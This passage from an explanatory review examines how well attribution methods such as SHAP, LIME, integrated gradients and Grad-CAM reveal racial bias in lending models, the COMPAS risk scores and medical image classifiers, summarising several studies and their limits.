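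The researchers conclude that models with unequal outcomes also show signs of an unfair process, such as unequal contributions from race or heavy reliance on inputs unrelated to the task. Marital status, sex, age and race ranked among the most influential inputs in most of their models, and a work-related input, weekly hours, ranked first only in California. A second type of model, XGBoost, gave similar results. But every model that received race as an input also had a racial gap, so the study does not estimate how often these methods would implicate race in a model that did not use it.

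### Averages that hide the direction of bias

To compare groups, Papanikou and colleagues had to combine many explanations into one number for each input. One option is to average the absolute values, which measures how much an input matters regardless of direction. Suppose race adds 0.05 to the score of every white person and subtracts 0.05 from the score of every Black person. The average absolute value is 0.05 in both groups, so comparing them shows no difference. The ordinary averages are +0.05 and −0.05, and their difference of 0.10 reveals the bias.

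Averages of absolute attributions can hide the direction of an effect. On Adult, LIME's absolute attributions to sex averaged almost the same for men and women, although sex mostly lowered women's scores. In signed averages, positive and negative attributions can cancel out, as those to area did under the postcode rule, so an auditor needs both kinds of average.

### Whether the rankings deserve trust

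Papanikou and colleagues also tested whether the explanations ranked inputs in a sensible order. For 500 people in the Adult test data, they ranked the inputs with each method, then replaced the inputs with their averages one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking should make the predicted probability fall quickly. All three methods beat a random ranking, and LIME and SHAP produced the steepest initial falls. The researchers take this as evidence that people can trust the rankings to some extent.

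Beating a random ranking is weak evidence about race, because a method can do it by putting a few powerful inputs near the top, however it ranks the rest. LIME and SHAP both passed this test on Adult, where one gave a racial difference near zero and the other −0.092. The test also replaces inputs with averages, which creates impossible cases, such as someone with the average of several marital statuses. Frye and colleagues found the same weakness in interventional SHAP.

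### Tools that look for the source of a lending gap

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger evaluation of whether commercial and open-source tools could find the inputs behind a racial gap in lending. The nonprofit research centre FinRegLab ran the project with researchers at Stanford. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers added tools based on SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values to measure how much the model's performance drops.

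The researchers used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 credit card applicants to train four models to predict serious default within two years. Two were simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two were complex, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network that each used 652 inputs. None of the models received race as an input. The records did not contain it either, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations, and compared non-Hispanic white applicants with a single group of Black and Hispanic applicants.

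Six companies and the research team submitted lists of the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between the groups. Most of the tools combined an input's importance to the model and its association with group membership. The simplest SHAP tool took the inputs most correlated with group membership and kept the ten with the largest SHAP values. Other tools compared average SHAP values between the groups, much like the decomposition described earlier.

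Three submissions did not measure importance. One listed the inputs that best predicted group membership. The other two removed an input's extreme values, either by dropping the applicants who had them or by replacing those values with the average, and then recalculated the gap.

The researchers had no known answer to compare the lists with, so they tested them in two ways. First, they resampled the applicants so that a listed input, such as the number of bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups. They then recalculated the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority group's. A ratio of 1 means no gap, and approval rates of 40% for the minority group and 80% for the majority group give a ratio of 0.5. Second, without resampling, they shifted all ten listed inputs in the direction that should help the minority group. In both tests,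 they compared the results with those from changing randomly chosen inputs.

| How the tools chose inputs | Submissions | Equalizing one input: beat random | Equalizing one input: average rise in ratio | Shifting ten inputs: beat random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and association with group | 6 | 98% | 0.17 | 55% |
| LIME or permutation importance and association with group | 2 | 88% | 0.17 | 63% |
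| No measure of importance | 3 | 19% | 0.06 | 33% |

The tools that measured how much each input mattered to the model did much better in the first test, and the choice between SHAP and another method made little difference. A tool that only measures how well inputs predict race may list some that the model barely uses.

However, a tool can pass the first test by listing an input that is only correlated with the one the model uses. Applicants with many bankruptcies usually have other problems on their records, so equalizing bankruptcies also equalizes much else. In the logistic regression, equalizing a random input raised the ratio by 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a listed input. The difference was larger in the XGBoost model, where the increases were 0.04 and 0.12.

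The second test isolates the listed inputs. The results were poor for the complex models. Shifting the ten inputs raised the logistic regression's average ratio from 0.57 to 0.84 but lowered the XGBoost model's from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4% of submissions improved the XGBoost ratio. In a complex model, the same change can lower one applicant's predicted risk and raise another's, so no single shift helps everyone. The tools did better on the gap in average predicted risk than on approvals. On that measure, the tools that used importance beat random inputs about 80% of the time, compared with 42% for the others.

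Finding the inputs behind a gap also did not show lenders how to close it. Two companies recommended dropping the inputs most closely tied to the disparity, but retraining without them did not shrink the gap much and often made predictions of default considerably worse. Other inputs can stand in for the dropped ones, just as they can when race is deleted. Automated searches that compared many models, or that penalized disparity during training, reduced the gap with less loss of accuracy.

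Blattner and colleagues say they can rank the tools against one another and against random choices, but cannot confirm that any tool found the inputs that caused the disparity. The data provider hid the names of some inputs, which prevented the companies from using their knowledge of lending. The models had larger disparities than lenders' own models usually do, because they had not gone through the usual rounds of testing and revision. Combining Black and Hispanic applicants could have hidden a problem that affected only one group. Because no model received race as an input, the evaluation tested only whether tools can find proxies for it.

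### How often methods disagree

The lending lists also show how much explanations of the same model can differ. The table gives the average number of inputs, out of ten, that two submissions shared. The high-fidelity row covers the three submissions that did best in the tests above.

| Submissions compared | Simple models | Complex models | Complex models, related inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
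| All SHAP-based tools | 5.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| High-fidelity tools | 7.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Tools with no measure of importance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Two random lists of ten from 652 inputs would share about 0.15 inputs on average, so even an overlap of 2.1 is far above chance. But a lender who switched from one SHAP-based tool to another would typically see eight of the ten inputs change.

Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool may list mortgage payments 30 days late while another lists those 60 days late. The table's last column counts such inputs as matches if they describe the same kind of information, and Blattner and colleagues conclude that this kind of grouping removes much of the disagreement among good tools. The table supports a weaker conclusion, since grouping raised the best tools' overlap only from 5.7 to 6.8. Grouping inputs by type of loan instead raised the overlap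 to 8.3, but with only four categories, even poor lists would often match.

Disagreement was greater when the tools suggested changes that would get individual refused applicants approved within a year. For 62% of applicants under the logistic regression and 88% under the XGBoost model, two tools' suggestions had no input in common. Both tools could still be right, because an applicant may have several routes to approval. The same tool may also be right to list different inputs for different models, because models trained on the same data may well rely on different parts of it. On average, a tool's lists for the two complex models shared 3.6 inputs.

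If an input is missing from one tool's list, an auditor looking for racial proxies therefore has only weak evidence that the model ignores it. Agreement between two tools is stronger evidence, but less so when both start from the same SHAP values, because they may share the same errors.

### Whether explanations are less faithful for some groups

An explanation method can do well on average and still do worse for one racial group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this using fidelity, which is how closely a simple explanation model reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. For N cases,

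fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

where B is the original model, E is the explanation model and L scores their agreement, for example 1 if they make the same prediction and 0 if they do not.

One study tested four explanation methods on data from finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. Some, such as LIME, fit a separate explanation to each case, while others fit one simple model to all the cases. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% lower than the overall average. These figures come from different measures of the gap, and both are maximums across several kinds of protected group, so neither is an estimate for race.

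Average fidelity easily hides differences between groups when one group is small. If 90% of applicants are white and 10% are Black, an explanation model that matches the original on 98% of white applicants and 78% of Black applicants has an overall fidelity of 96%.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how errors in an explanation distort the outcome gap it displays. Write the explanation's output as the original output plus an error, E(x) = B(x) + ε(x). Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

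gap shown by E = gap in B + (average ε in group a − average ε in group b)

Suppose a model approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, a gap of 20 points. If an explanation model matches every decision on white applicants but approves 62% of Black applicants, its gap is only 8 points. Anyone who judged the original model by this explanation would miss more than half of the disparity.

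The proof concerns average errors, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. An explanation that wrongly approves 10% of Black applicants and wrongly refuses another 10% has 80% fidelity for them but still shows the correct gap in approval rates. Low fidelity for one group therefore does not always hide bias from an auditor, though it gives many people a wrong account of the decisions made about them. An explanation with high fidelity can also fail to reveal bias. If postcode closely tracks race, an explanation model based on postcode can almost perfectly reproduce the decisions of a model that uses race.

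An explanation may describe a model less accurately for a smaller group partly because that group contributes little to the data used to fit the explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this by balancing the groups, and by giving more weight to the groups that the explanation served worst. Both approaches narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them, so group size cannot be the whole cause. The shape of the model may also matter. A straight line may describe it well where most white applicants fall but badly where most Black applicants fall, regardless of the size of each group. Explanations can also pick up information about group membership indirectly through other inputs, which the researchers identify as an important contributor to the gaps.

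Popoola and Sheppard later sorted the causes of unequal explanations into three kinds: how the data represent each group, a mismatch between the explanation and the model, and differences in what people can do with an explanation. They describe how unbalanced data can lead to unequal chances of getting a decision reversed. There is less evidence for the last step. Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger fidelity gaps could make decisions less accurate for some groups, but only in a simulation.

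### The dispute over COMPAS

The explanation methods tested on income and lending data require running the model on altered inputs. Outsiders cannot do this with COMPAS, the program that produced the Broward County reoffending scores, because its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the calculation secret. They have to infer how COMPAS works from its scores and what is known about the defendants.

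In 2016, the news organization ProPublica analyzed risk scores from COMPAS. It reported that among defendants who committed no further crimes, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged as high risk, as Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) recounts. ProPublica also fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the scores from facts about each defendant, and concluded that being Black led to a higher score even after accounting for sex and criminal history. This second claim concerns how COMPAS produces its scores, not just the outcomes.

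Northpointe replied the same year, disputing each claim of racial bias and the definition of fairness behind it. Reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. One alternative to comparing error rates is predictive parity, which requires that people flagged as high risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. Suppose 50 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants reoffend. A score flags 50 Black defendants, of whom 30 reoffend, and 40 white defendants, of whom 24 reoffend. Predictive parity holds because 60% of those flagged in each group reoffend. But the score wrongly flags 40% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend (20 of 50) and 27% of the white defendants who do not reoffend (16 of 60).

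The argument about definitions did not settle whether COMPAS depends on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica's regression could not settle it either, because it made a wrong assumption about age. Suppose, for example, that a score depends only on age and is 8 at age 26 and 4 at age 40, but a regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 alike. If 70% of the Black defendants in that band are 26 and the rest are 40, their average score is 6.8. If the proportions are reversed for white defendants, their average is 5.2. The regression would attribute the 1.6-point difference to race, even though race did not affect the score.

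To find out how COMPAS treats age, Rudin and colleagues began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret, and the last three terms are subscales that Northpointe calculates from a questionnaire. The researchers reasoned as follows:

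1. Only the two age terms lower the score. At any given age, the lowest possible score therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has the minimum on every subscale.
2. If the data contain such a person at most ages, then the lowest scores, plotted against age, show the contribution of age alone.
3. According to the formula, those points should form a straight line. Random error should not disturb it, because a computer program calculates the scores.
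4. In the Broward County data, the points form a curve.

Rudin and colleagues estimated the curve and subtracted it from each defendant's score. They found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history. They also found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, so the gap in error rates does not establish that COMPAS uses race either.

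This is a good reason to reject ProPublica's inference, but it does not prove the opposite. The subtraction assumes that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from its inputs, that only the age terms can be negative, and that the lowest-risk person exists at most ages. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for only one of the five subscales used in the two COMPAS scores they studied, criminal involvement. They had eight of the nine items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

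Proxies for race are most likely among the missing items. One is about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues describe such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status. They criticize two other attempts to reconstruct COMPAS because a fitted model may attribute to age the effect of missing answers that are correlated with it. Similarly, even with the right curve for age, a regression could give race a positive weight because COMPAS uses answers about work or education that differ between racial groups. Neither side's data can confirm or rule out this kind of proxy dependence.

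Northpointe responded to this analysis too. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), quotes the company as calling the formula a "clearly informal description" in a guide for practitioners, where it said technical details about transforming variables did not belong. Rudin and her colleagues take this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had suspected. They also point out that reporters and officials could easily read a published equation the way they did.

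Northpointe also objected that some of Rudin and colleagues' tests had removed age but kept age at first arrest, which is correlated with it. The researchers replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. Northpointe's other objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. Only the company could have supplied this correction, and it improved the reconstruction. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, the relationship between the scores and criminal history became somewhat clearer.

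It is still unclear how much weight COMPAS gives to criminal history, and whether answers about work, education and drug use raise Black defendants' scores. Someone with the program could investigate the effect of those answers by changing them and recalculating the scores. Northpointe says every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic, so a county could run this test, but a defendant could not. In Wisconsin, defendants learn from the presentence report only that the method is proprietary, not how it produced their score.

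## What saliency maps show when an image classifier relies on race

Unlike the inputs to COMPAS, which have names, an image classifier's inputs are pixels. A saliency map can show which regions of an image affected the output, but the viewer still has to work out what about those regions mattered, which for race is usually harder than finding them.

### How the maps are made

The simplest saliency map is a gradient map. The software runs the network on an image, takes one output, such as the score for a disease, and calculates how quickly that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attribution for pixel i is

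|∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

where x is the image and F is the score. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation lets only positive signals pass back through the network's layers, which produces finer detail.

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole score is due to x. Similarly, a cue to race could be so strong that slightly more or less of it would not change the classifier's score, and the cue would not be highlighted in the gradient map.

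Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid this problem:

1. Choose a baseline image that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one.
2. Create a series of images that change gradually from the baseline to the real image.
3. Calculate every pixel's gradient in each image of the series.
4. Average each pixel's gradients and multiply the result by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value.

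In symbols, with x′ as the baseline,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so x's attribution equals the full change in the output. Integrated gradients is complete because the attributions always add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's. It is also linear, so the impossibility theorem described earlier applies to it as well as to SHAP.

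The choice of baseline affects how well a saliency map shows the effect of dark skin. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that a pixel matching the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two. Suppose a classifier's score for "healthy" is the average brightness of a photograph, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a dark-skinned patient's photograph has a brightness of 0.2 throughout. With a black baseline, the attributions explain why the score is 0.2 rather than 0, so they add up to 0.2 and the map is faint. With a white baseline, they explain why the score is 0.2 rather than 1, so they add up to −0.8 and the map is strong. Only the white baseline shows how much the patient's darker skin lowered the score, but Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which here is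 the black one.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses several other baselines and their assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such proofs take the type of method and the path between the images as given, and they do not establish which baseline an analyst should use.

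Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with regions and needs no baseline. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, converts a picture into a stack of feature maps. Each one is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 cells in the networks they used, that records where one learned feature appears. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of feature maps and combines them:

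1. Calculate how the score for the chosen class, y, changes with each cell of each feature map Aᵏ.
2. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get the map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)
4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the original image.

Because of the third step, the map omits any region where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. If a network lowers its disease score when it detects signs that a patient is Black, the map for "disease" may show nothing. An auditor investigating missed diagnoses would need the version Selvaraju and colleagues describe that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight evidence against a class.

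Grad-CAM is approximate even as a guide to location. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps for 2,510 photographs with how much the network's output changed when they covered patches of each image. The rank correlation was 0.25, which is low but higher than the 0.17 to 0.22 they found for three older methods.

### Where, but not what

When a heatmap highlights a cheek, the network may be responding to a lesion, to skin tone or to the lighting. The location can still be informative in some cases. *CAMEO* (2026) describes how a skin classifier can learn to treat the tone of the healthy skin around a lesion as evidence for a diagnosis, if photographs of that diagnosis show lighter skin more often. A map that highlighted the surrounding skin would be a useful warning of this. But skin tone also affects the colour of the lesion, so the classifier could still be relying on skin tone even if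 the map highlighted only the lesion. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) notes that a network's features for suspicious colours may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

They also distinguish cues with a clear location, such as a plaster or a ruler, from those without one, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness. A small example shows how a heatmap can miss a cue that has no location. A photograph is divided into four regions, with a lesion in the first. One feature map responds to the lesion and another to skin tone, which is the same in all four regions. Two classifiers, A and B, both give the lesion feature a weight of 0.5, but A gives skin tone no weight, while B gives it 0.5.

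| Region | Lesion feature | Skin-tone feature | Grad-CAM, classifier A | Grad-CAM, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total score | | | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Skin tone accounts for 2.0 of classifier B's score of 2.5. But many programs assign the coldest colour to the lowest value on each map and the hottest to the highest. With that scaling, the two heatmaps look identical, each showing a hot lesion on a cold background.

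Information about race is similarly spread across a chest X-ray, and radiologists found no pattern in the saliency maps of networks trained to recognize it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that, in skin images, models that process text and pictures treated blue or purple ink, which doctors use to mark lesions for biopsy, as a sign of cancer. The researchers confirmed this by adding ink marks to computer-generated pictures of plain skin. When the prompt included example cases, the ink no longer affected the models' answers on the lightest skin but still did on the darkest. The researchers argue that saliency maps would also have struggled to locate a feature spread so widely over the image.

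In a well-known success, saliency maps also helped reveal gender bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It scored only 82% on new test images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers included more male nurses and female doctors in a training set of the same size, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%.

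The map helped here because a face should have no bearing on whether someone is a doctor, so highlighting there was suspicious in itself. But a highlighted face is as consistent with reliance on race or age as on gender. The researchers identified gender from the pattern of errors and the makeup of the training images. With a skin or X-ray classifier, it is hard even to suspect a problem from the map, because the regions that carry information about race are often ones a doctor would examine too.

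### A controlled test with planted cues

A strange-looking heatmap may result from a fault in the network or in the method that drew the map. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that reliably separated the two, so they argued from axioms. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues addressed this problem by building networks whose faults they already knew.

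The experiments used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying dog breeds. In each task, the training images of one class had a planted cue, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty had a tag reading "MGH".

To check that a network relied on the cue, they took images that lacked it and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue and measured how often the network switched to that class. They called a network reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10% for all three cues and every class.

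The researchers then compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They calculated three measures:

- The known-cue measure compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of reliant and clean networks on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a viewer who did not know about the cue.
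- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of clean and reliant networks on images with the cue. A high value is bad, because the clean network looks guilty. A variant compares the clean network's map with the ideal map.

The tests covered gradient maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. The table shows how similar each network's map is to the ideal map for the tag.

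| Task | Network relies on the tag | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

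The maps highlighted the tag for both reliant and clean networks. With dog breeds, the gradient maps of clean networks matched the ideal map slightly better than those of reliant networks. Guided Backpropagation had the highest detection scores but also gave the most false alarms. Earlier research found that its maps barely change when a network's upper layers change, so its high scores may partly reflect how prominent the tag is in the picture.

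The blur was much harder to detect. On hand X-rays, the known-cue measure fell to between 0.13 and 0.21. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure, but the paper's text matches the lower figures.) The false-alarm measure stayed around 0.5.

On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps of reliant and clean networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not clearly reveal an unknown cue. The low figures weakly support this, because they mean the maps did differ. The study lacks a comparison between two separately trained clean networks, which would show how much difference to expect when neither network is reliant.

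### Whether people noticed the planted cues

The same team tested whether people could use the explanations. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to recommend. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the participants about possible false cues.

Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one type of explanation. The explanations included SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Concept scores measure how strongly a class prediction responds to a concept defined by example images. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

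| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only participants who rejected the reliant model were those who knew about the possible cues and saw concept scores. The concept scores had an advantage because someone has to choose which concepts to test, and the planted cue was among them. Heatmaps made participants who had not been warned less confident in the reliant model but did not lead them to reject it. Their median rating was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without any explanation, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant.

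### What carries over to race

None of the planted cues was race, and they differ from it in ways that mostly make race harder to detect. A tag is a small object that anyone can see, whereas the signs of race in an X-ray are more like the blur, where the maps did worst. The planted cues also switched the output at least 85% of the time. Race is likely to have a smaller effect, as in the earlier example of fluid around the lungs, where it moved an estimate from 50% to 34%.

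An auditor checking for racial bias does at least know which attribute to suspect, whereas the experiment was mainly about cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a cue to examine maps of images that contain it, for the class associated with it. This is less helpful for race than for a tag, because the auditor can compare images with and without a tag, but every X-ray carries whatever signs of race the patient's body and the scanning process leave. Knowing that race may matter also doesn't tell the auditor which pixels would show it.

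The false alarms apply most directly to race. If a face or a patch of skin is prominent in a picture, a heatmap may highlight it even if the network doesn't use it. An auditor who took every highlighted face as evidence of racial bias would wrongly flag some networks that don't use race.

### A more favourable result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by replacing the human viewer with a second classifier. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, then used integrated gradients to produce heatmaps from all of them. They trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds of heatmap apart using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

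The reasoning comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D(heatmaps of clean networks, heatmaps of reliant networks)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when the two kinds of heatmap have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers rarely come close enough to the ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

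The networks had to recognize shapes in two sets of artificial images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered three-dimensional scenes). The last two columns cover images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class not linked to it.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | 3dshapes, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
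| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Heatmaps therefore contain information about a network's reliance on a cue even when the cue is absent from the picture or has no location. But people usually cannot see that information. Cardozo and colleagues report that the 3dshapes heatmaps of unrelated images showed no obvious sign of a problem, although the second classifier almost always classified them correctly.

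They also criticize the three measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In their tests, artificial heatmaps made of pure noise scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on all three, nearly the same as ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had put the similarity of two random images below 0.001, so the similarity index presumably depends heavily on how the maps are scaled. This weakens conclusions based on the index but doesn't affect the study of 200 people.

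The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues measured whether a map resembles the cue and whether a person reacts to it. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether a program trained on 140 networks labelled as reliant or clean can find any difference between the two kinds. To build that program for race, an auditor would need dozens of networks known to use race and dozens known not to, and would have to assume that the network being audited resembles them. The artificial images are also much simpler than X-rays, and the different results for dSprites and 3dshapes show how much the score depends on the images.

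### From single maps to comparisons of many

If the evidence in one heatmap is too faint to see, an auditor can try combining many. Pahde and colleagues review one approach, which searches a dataset for images with unusual explanations and shows them to an expert. This works well for finding reliance on plasters and rulers, which appear in a minority of images. It seems less suited to race, because signs of race are present to some degree in every image and may not make any explanation stand out.

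*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) compared average heatmaps across models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI. The models used two designs, ResNet50 and SwinTransformer. Both could also learn to recognize race from the scans, as in the brain MRI study described earlier.

The researchers then trained each design on two versions of the Alzheimer's data. In the baseline version, healthy and sick participants had the same racial mix. In the biased version, one combination of race and diagnosis was over-represented in training and the opposite combination in testing, so a network that used race as a shortcut would do badly. Performance dropped, but less than in matching experiments with sex. The dataset had only 85 Black participants, which limited how unbalanced the researchers could make the biased version.

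They could not find a common pattern by looking at the Grad-CAM maps, so they turned them into rankings. They aligned every map with an atlas of the brain, ranked the regions by average attribution in each scan, and averaged the ranks over all the test scans. This gave a profile for the baseline model, the biased model and the race classifier. From these they calculated two differences:

B = biased profile − baseline profile

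P = race profile − baseline profile

If biased training pushes a diagnostic network toward the regions that reveal race, B and P should be correlated. For race, the rank correlation was 0.32 with ResNet50 (p < 0.001) and 0.08 with SwinTransformer, which was not significant (p = 0.41). For sex, the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.85.

The 0.32 is weaker evidence than its p-value implies, because both differences subtract the same baseline profile and this alone makes them correlated. Suppose the three profiles vary equally and the race profile is unrelated to the other two. If ρ is the correlation between the biased and baseline profiles, the expected correlation between B and P is

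√(1 − ρ) / 2

This is 0.16 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.32 when ρ is 0.6. When Achara and colleagues ran a further test that allowed for the shared baseline, the result for race became significant for SwinTransformer and was no longer significant for ResNet50. SwinTransformer also had the less stable heatmaps. The researchers conclude that shortcut learning based on race does occur, but say that stronger evidence would require more Black participants. Their maps are much better evidence of shortcut learning for sex than for race.

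### OSCAR

Most of the same team developed the idea into a general method called OSCAR, described in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). OSCAR also compares three models: the one under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by the protected attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. The auditor divides the images into regions, ranks the regions in each heatmap, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images.

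The main result is a partial correlation. It measures how similar the audited model's profile is to the attribute model's, after removing whatever each shares with the baseline. If r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles, and T, S and B stand for the audited, attribute and baseline models, then

partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Suppose the baseline profile correlates at 0.5 with the audited model's profile and at 0.4 with the attribute model's. If the audited and attribute profiles correlate at 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.6 / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.76. If they correlate at only 0.2, it is zero, because the baseline accounts for all of their similarity. Unlike the subtraction in the earlier study, this calculation does not create a correlation between unrelated profiles.

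The experiments tested gender and sex, not race. The tasks were to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. The researchers made the audited models' training data extremely unbalanced. In the photographs, for example, 4,975 of 5,000 women were blond and 4,975 of 5,000 men were not. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for MRI.

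As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell and accuracy rose for the worst-served group. Yet a probe could still predict sex from the features about as well as before. With ResNet50 and X-rays, the probe's AUC was 0.92 for the model trained on the most unbalanced data and 0.91 for the one trained on balanced data. OSCAR therefore detected a change in how much the models used sex that the probe mostly missed.

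The researchers also used OSCAR's maps to reduce the influence of suspect regions when the model ran, which tests whether the maps mark the right regions. When ResNet50 classified hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose only from 26% to 30% with ResNet50 and fell slightly with a second model design. The researchers suggest that the signs of sex are more spread out in X-rays than in faces and overlap with the signs of disease. If the signs of race are also spread out, knowing where they are may do little to correct a model.

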